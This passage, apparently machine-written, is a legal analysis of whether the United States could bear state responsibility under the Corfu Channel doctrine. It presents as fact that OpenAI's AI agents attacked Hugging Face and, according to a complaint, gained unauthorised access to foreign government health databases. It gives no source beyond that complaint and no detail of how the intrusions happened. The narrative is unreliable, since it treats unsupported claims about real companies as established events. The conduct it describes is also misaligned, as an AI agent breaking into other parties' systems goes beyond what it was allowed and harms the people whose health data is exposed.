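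None of this makes the United States responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI is a private company and nobody has suggested that officials directed its agents. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing health information. An affected government could rely on another part of *Corfu Channel*, which held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. That government would probably struggle to show that the United States knew of the danger before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. If a similar intrusion happened after that date, the United States would have a much weaker defence that it had no warning.
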